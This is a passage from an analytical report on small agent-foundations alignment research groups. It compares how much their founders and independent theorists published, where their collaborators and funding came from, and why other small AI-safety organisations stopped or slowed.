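|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armstrong | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Demski | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Kosoy's output rose. When she appeared on AXRP in March 2021, she had written three papers in about five years of alignment research, or 0.6 a year. The first came out in 2016, before the table starts. From the start of 2022 to October 2026 she published eight, or about 1.7 a year. Three of the eight belong to a series on predicting highly repetitive sequences, and counting them as one paper gives about 1.25 a year, still about twice the earlier rate. But none of the eight appeared in ALTER's first two years.

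Part of the increase comes from a change of format, from long forum posts to papers. In November 2021 Kosoy published infra-Bayesian physicalism, her extension of infra-Bayesianism to reasoning about computations, as a forum post with an estimated reading time of 42 minutes on LessWrong, and put the proofs in two more posts. Since May 2024 she has announced new results in posts that take a minute or two to read and link to a paper. The table therefore shows nothing for 2021, although she published a substantial theory that year.

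The company made no clear difference to how much Armstrong published. He published seven papers from 2017 to 2021 and seven from 2022 to 2025. Over a shorter period, his output more than doubled, from two papers in 2019 to 2021 to five in 2022 to 2024. But two of the 2022 papers came out by the end of March, within about six weeks of the company's announcement, so he and his co-authors must have done most of the work on them earlier.

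Much of the research in this field appears only as forum posts. The next table gives the number of posts under *Agent Foundations*, a subject tag on the forum LessWrong. These counts are minimums because the tag page does not show who wrote joint posts. A joint post is included only if another source identifies its authors. A dash means a count of zero.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
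|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Altair | – | – | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Leake | – | – | 2 | – | – | – |
| Wentworth | – | 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| Demski | – | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Eisenstat | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |

These numbers are even rougher than the paper counts. The table has a dash for Wentworth in 2025, but his profile page, *johnswentworth*, lists 12 posts from the first half of that year or just after, including two mathematical problems with cash prizes. A low number in the table is therefore poor evidence that somebody did little research. Readers' votes don't help much either, since Kosoy's question about which skincare products work got more points than the announcement of any of her papers.

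Judging by their titles, seven of Kosoy's 16 posts are about recruiting or teaching, including a reading list, two sets of video lectures and a prize offered through ALTER. Altair's two posts from before September 2024 set out a research agenda and a research problem. Of his seven since then, four advertise or review Dovetail's fellowship and talks, and the other three are short essays. Running a group evidently takes up some of a founder's writing time.

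### Who else did the research?

Dovetail is the best example of a group producing work its founder probably would not have done alone. Harwood wrote a post on ruling out lookup tables as a form of agent, Winter Cross wrote about the structure of finite policies, and Cifuentes proved his theorems about world models. Altair, the founder, had reported no results of his own after three years of research. To get started, Dovetail needed money to pay other people and someone willing to organise them.

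Kosoy was working with Appel, her closest collaborator, before she had an organisation. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) introduces infra-Bayesian physicalism as their joint work, and the two had already developed infra-Bayesianism together. The American project could later pay Appel a salary. It also hired Szucs, and CORAL later added Pathak. These hires are probably the clearest benefit Kosoy's research got from having an employer.

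But she also found people without using her own organisation. She advertised places to work with her through MATS in 2023 and through PIBBSS, another fellowship programme, in 2026. Several other people, including Brittany Gelb and Marcus Ogren, have written posts about her theory on LessWrong. A researcher with a well-developed agenda can attract collaborators through existing programmes, but those collaborators still need funding when the programme ends.

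Armstrong was the only author of three of his seven papers from 2017 to 2021, and had eight different co-authors on the other four. He has had co-authors on all seven of his papers since then, and Gorman worked on at least six of them. The two were already doing research together when they decided to found the company, so their partnership did not begin with it.

Leake published a formal account of QACI, written with Persson, less than two months after Orthogonal was announced. The short gap suggests that they had begun before the announcement or that having a second researcher helped a great deal. No other named researcher joined, and the organisation did not go on to produce a steady series of results.

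### What else changed at the same time?

Kosoy's doctorate is one of at least three other possible explanations for her increase in papers. She is a doctoral student in the group of Shay Moran, a learning theorist at the Technion, and describes her doctoral research and her work for CORAL and ALTER as "one and the same". Doctoral students have strong reasons to publish, so one cannot credit her papers to the organisation alone. A profile she wrote around the beginning of 2025 mentions ALTER and the Long-Term Future Fund but no doctorate, so the doctorate may explain her papers from 2025 and 2026 better than those from 2024.

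The ARIA contract began in 2024, and Appel was on the payroll by the middle of that year. Government research programmes normally expect some visible output, which is easier to produce with a full-time collaborator. ALTER's legal status mattered for both the contract and the hiring, because somebody had to sign the contract and pay the salaries. But Ashgro did most of this for the American team, and would have done the same for a project unconnected with ALTER.

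Kosoy's own opinions are another possible reason. In comments on LessWrong, she criticised MIRI for engaging too little with earlier research and for being poorly organised. Someone with those views would want to publish in the journals and conferences that other learning theorists follow, whoever employed her.

She had mostly kept quiet about these criticisms while MIRI was paying her. MIRI never put pressure on her, but she found it "unnerving to criticize the people who write your paycheck". Moving to her own group gave her more freedom to criticise MIRI, but the general problem remains because she still depends on a small number of funders.

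At Aligned AI, the subject of the research changed more than the amount. Armstrong's earlier papers were mostly theoretical, on questions such as whether one can infer people's preferences from their behaviour. The company wanted staff who could move quickly from theory to a model, test it and return to the theory, according to *Stuart Armstrong*. The later posts listed alongside Armstrong's *Aligned AI AMA* (2022) are about ChatGPT, CoinRun and GPT-4o, and he wrote each one alone or with Gorman. Arb Research's 2025 survey lists him among people who adjust language models during training.

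Armstrong's interest in practical work probably led to the company more than the reverse. He thought his ideas were ready to implement before he had any customers. A company that hopes to sell software has a reason to work on existing AI systems, but many university researchers also turned to language models in the same years.

Funders also influenced the research directly. ARIA's deadline for the 2026 fellowship may have encouraged Dovetail to offer more precisely defined problems. Altair would have faced the same deadline if ARIA had funded him personally. The most visible change for Leake was coming to prefer simpler ideas to QACI.

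### Theorists who founded nothing

John Wentworth never set up an organisation of this kind, and he has published far more often than Kosoy. His profile lists 20 posts between October 2024 and July 2025, six of them apparently joint work. Kosoy's latest 20 posts as of June 2025 span almost 43 months, so Wentworth posted almost five times as often. But many of his posts are on other subjects, such as romantic relationships and epigenetics, and a short essay takes much less work than a set of proofs. Still, he had been an independent researcher since at least 2021 and did not need an institution to keep going.

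He also didn't need an organisation to find a long-term partner, David Lorell, who works with him on natural latents. They almost certainly wrote the September 2025 joint post *Natural Latents*. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a separate grant for each of them, paid through an existing charity. CORAL also had about two people at the time.

Demski found it harder to get funding after he left MIRI. dblp lists no papers by him between then and December 2025, but it lists only two from 2017 until he left. At that rate, the expected number for the 17 months after he left is about 0.4, so a gap this long would have been likely even if he had stayed. He published at least two posts on agent foundations in November 2025, one on two related theorems about agents that reason about their own proofs.

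Sam Eisenstat, who also worked at MIRI, posted a list of research directions for his theory of condensation in July 2026. He was recommended more money than CORAL in the previous year's funding round. His case and Wentworth's suggest that a well-known theorist can get a large grant without founding an organisation. A less well-known theorist might find it much harder, since even Demski, with years of experience at MIRI, had to search for funding.

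These researchers could also meet colleagues at conferences. LessWrong's tag includes announcements of agent foundations conferences at Carnegie Mellon University for 2025 and 2026, and the proceedings of another conference, ILIAD. A conference cannot replace daily work with a colleague, but it provides some of the benefits of a small organisation and costs attendees much less.

### How much can four founders show?

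Three of the four founders (all but Leake) and all three of the other theorists published something in 2025 or later. If exactly one of these seven people stopped, and each was equally likely to, the chance that it would be a founder is four in seven, or 57%. The difference is therefore no evidence that founding an organisation makes a researcher more or less likely to continue.

The comparison also favours independent researchers, because people remember the successful ones. Someone who spends a year on a grant, gets nowhere and takes a job in software may leave no public trace, whereas a failed organisation leaves a website, a funding record and perhaps an explanation. A fair test would have to follow everyone who received a first grant for this research in the same year, including those who later left the field.

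Founders also differ from other researchers before they start an organisation. Kosoy already had a programme with problems for others to work on, and Altair wanted a group whose research did not depend on him. People like this might have found collaborators without starting one. Counting papers does not measure their quality, and it is especially unfair to Orthogonal, which deliberately left some of its work unpublished.

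Dovetail's first fellowship shows that a group can start without a legal entity of its own. A large grant does not guarantee that a group will last. Orthogonal stood to receive about twelve times as much as Altair's first grant, but it has been quiet since 2024. Kosoy's research continued after ALTER lost its FTX money, but she also had personal funding, so it is hard to say whether the research would have stopped without an organisation.

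Kosoy thinks theorists need a community of their own, with organisations, conferences, training programmes, university laboratories and perhaps journals, because otherwise experimental AI safety research will attract nearly all the new people and money. She also thinks many people concluded that all research on agent foundations was doomed when MIRI gave up on it. If she is right, closing a prominent organisation can do more damage to a field than the loss of its staff.

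### What ended other small groups?

None of the theory groups has published a full account of why it stopped or slowed. The best available explanations come from three small organisations that did other kinds of work. Coordinal built software to automate AI safety research, AI Safety Support helped people enter the field, and the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) made tools for estimation and forecasting.

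Coordinal's founder lost two partners and had trouble with money. More than half of the company's $125,000 went on computing and contractors, and the rest could not pay two San Francisco salaries for more than six months. The founder then asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million for a year, to cover three engineers or researchers, contractors equal to about two more people, a half-time operations manager and $250,000 of computing. The founder had mostly moved on by April 2026, when Coefficient Giving refused because the team had too little research experience.

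The founder also thought that small grants might do more harm than good if they kept a project going without paying for what it needed. Theory groups are less exposed to this problem because they need little computing. At the Long-Term Future Fund's typical stipend, $125,000 would support one theorist for 15 months, before employment costs. But theory groups can face a similar problem. Altair's first grant paid for about half a year of full-time work, and the fellows spent most of that time learning the subject.

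Coordinal also had trouble because AI companies built similar tools faster. Anthropic's Claude Code made an early version of Coordinal's software unnecessary, and newer models matched test results that had cost the founder about $30,000 in computing. Aligned AI could face similar competition for its products that screen prompts and reduce bias. CORAL and Dovetail are less threatened. An AI system has already proved a conjecture close to one on Dovetail's list, but a group that is still deciding what to prove can use such a system as a tool.

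AI Safety Support ran out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on an application. Its founder learned only a few days after announcing the organisation's pause that the fund was short of money too. A donor who could have paid for a whole year had held back, assuming the delay meant the fund had concerns about the organisation. If the fund had explained the delay, the founder could have told the donor. Any group with few funders runs this risk, since each funder may be watching what the others do.

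Lack of money and the founder's burnout were both causes. By the end, the founder would not have wanted to run the organisation even with full funding. The Australian charity behind it continued to sponsor other projects. The founder's next project was Ashgro, the fiscal sponsor used by CORAL and Orthogonal.

QURI was founded in 2019 and stopped new development in 2026, when it had enough money to keep its main software running for at least four years. Its founder had been almost the only full-time worker for the previous year. He took a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind because he expected to do more good there. He was also frustrated by QURI's limited computing budget and worried that very capable AI might arrive soon. The tools remain online, and a few part-time contractors look after them.

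Someone offered to take over QURI to continue its mission. The founder replied that there was not much to take over, since it had no other staff, little intellectual property and a small community of users. A new organisation might do just as well. The same would be true of most theory groups if their founder left. Anyone can already build on Orthogonal's published mathematics, and a successor would gain little from its name.

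Of these three, Orthogonal looks most like QURI, because the views of its founder, Leake, changed and there is no sign that a shortage of money came first. This is only a guess, since Leake has not explained why the work stopped. None of the theory groups shows any public sign of a split between founders. Aligned AI would be the most vulnerable to one, because Armstrong and Gorman both hold senior positions and would have to settle who owned what.

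CORAL has more to hand over than QURI did, because it has several years of published results and two other researchers who know the theory. Kosoy still leads the research, raises money and recruits, so replacing her would be difficult. Dovetail has two leaders and a list of problems that do not depend on either of them. Its funding is less secure, because ARIA's grant is for a single project under Harwood's name.
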